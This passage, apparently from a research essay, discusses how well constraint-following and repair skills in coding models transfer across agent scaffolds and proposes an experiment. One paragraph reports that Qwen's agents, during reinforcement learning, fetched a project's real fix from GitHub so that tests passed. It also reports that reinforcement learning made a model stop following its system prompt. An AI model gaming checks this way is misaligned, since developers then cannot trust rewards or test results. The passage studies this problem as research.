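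In another of their experiments, at an earlier stage of training, they trained the model on recorded sessions from one scaffold and tested it in others. Performance rose steadily within the same scaffold, but much less of the gain carried over to the others. Training on OpenHands sessions helped little in SWE-agent, while training on SWE-agent sessions helped moderately in OpenHands. If skill at the same kind of repair depends this much on the scaffold, training on isolated functions may well lose some of its value when the model works in a scaffold.

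Repositories also make functional tests less trustworthy as a reward. During reinforcement learning, Qwen's agents learned to reconnect a project to GitHub or download its history, where they could find the real fix. The team had to block tool calls that combined a link to the repository with a network command. Passing the tests usually means that a model solved a single-function problem, but an agent with network access may have copied the solution.

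The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) is the closest work to constraint training in repositories. The developers used a generator to add suitable requirements to each software engineering task for agents, then fine-tuned the model on sessions that both solved the task and followed the requirements. They had found that without such examples, reinforcement learning made the model stop following its system prompt. Over half of the agent tasks earned no reward because the model broke a rule before its code was evaluated.

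The model was trained in the same setting where the developers want the skill, so the result doesn't show whether practice on single functions would have been enough. The requirements also include limits on tools, output formats and the role the model should play, which have little in common with naming rules or bans on loops.

A direct test could start with the models that Huang and colleagues trained. It would use rules of the types they were trained on, such as naming conventions, and place each rule in a single prompt, in a later turn and in a project file. Some of the rules could come from the library of 642 in *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark that compares instructions from different places in a coding agent's setup. Comparing each model before and after training would separate the effect of a new setting from the effect of a new constraint type. The smaller models might struggle to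 operate an agent's tools, so the test should also record how many tasks they finish.
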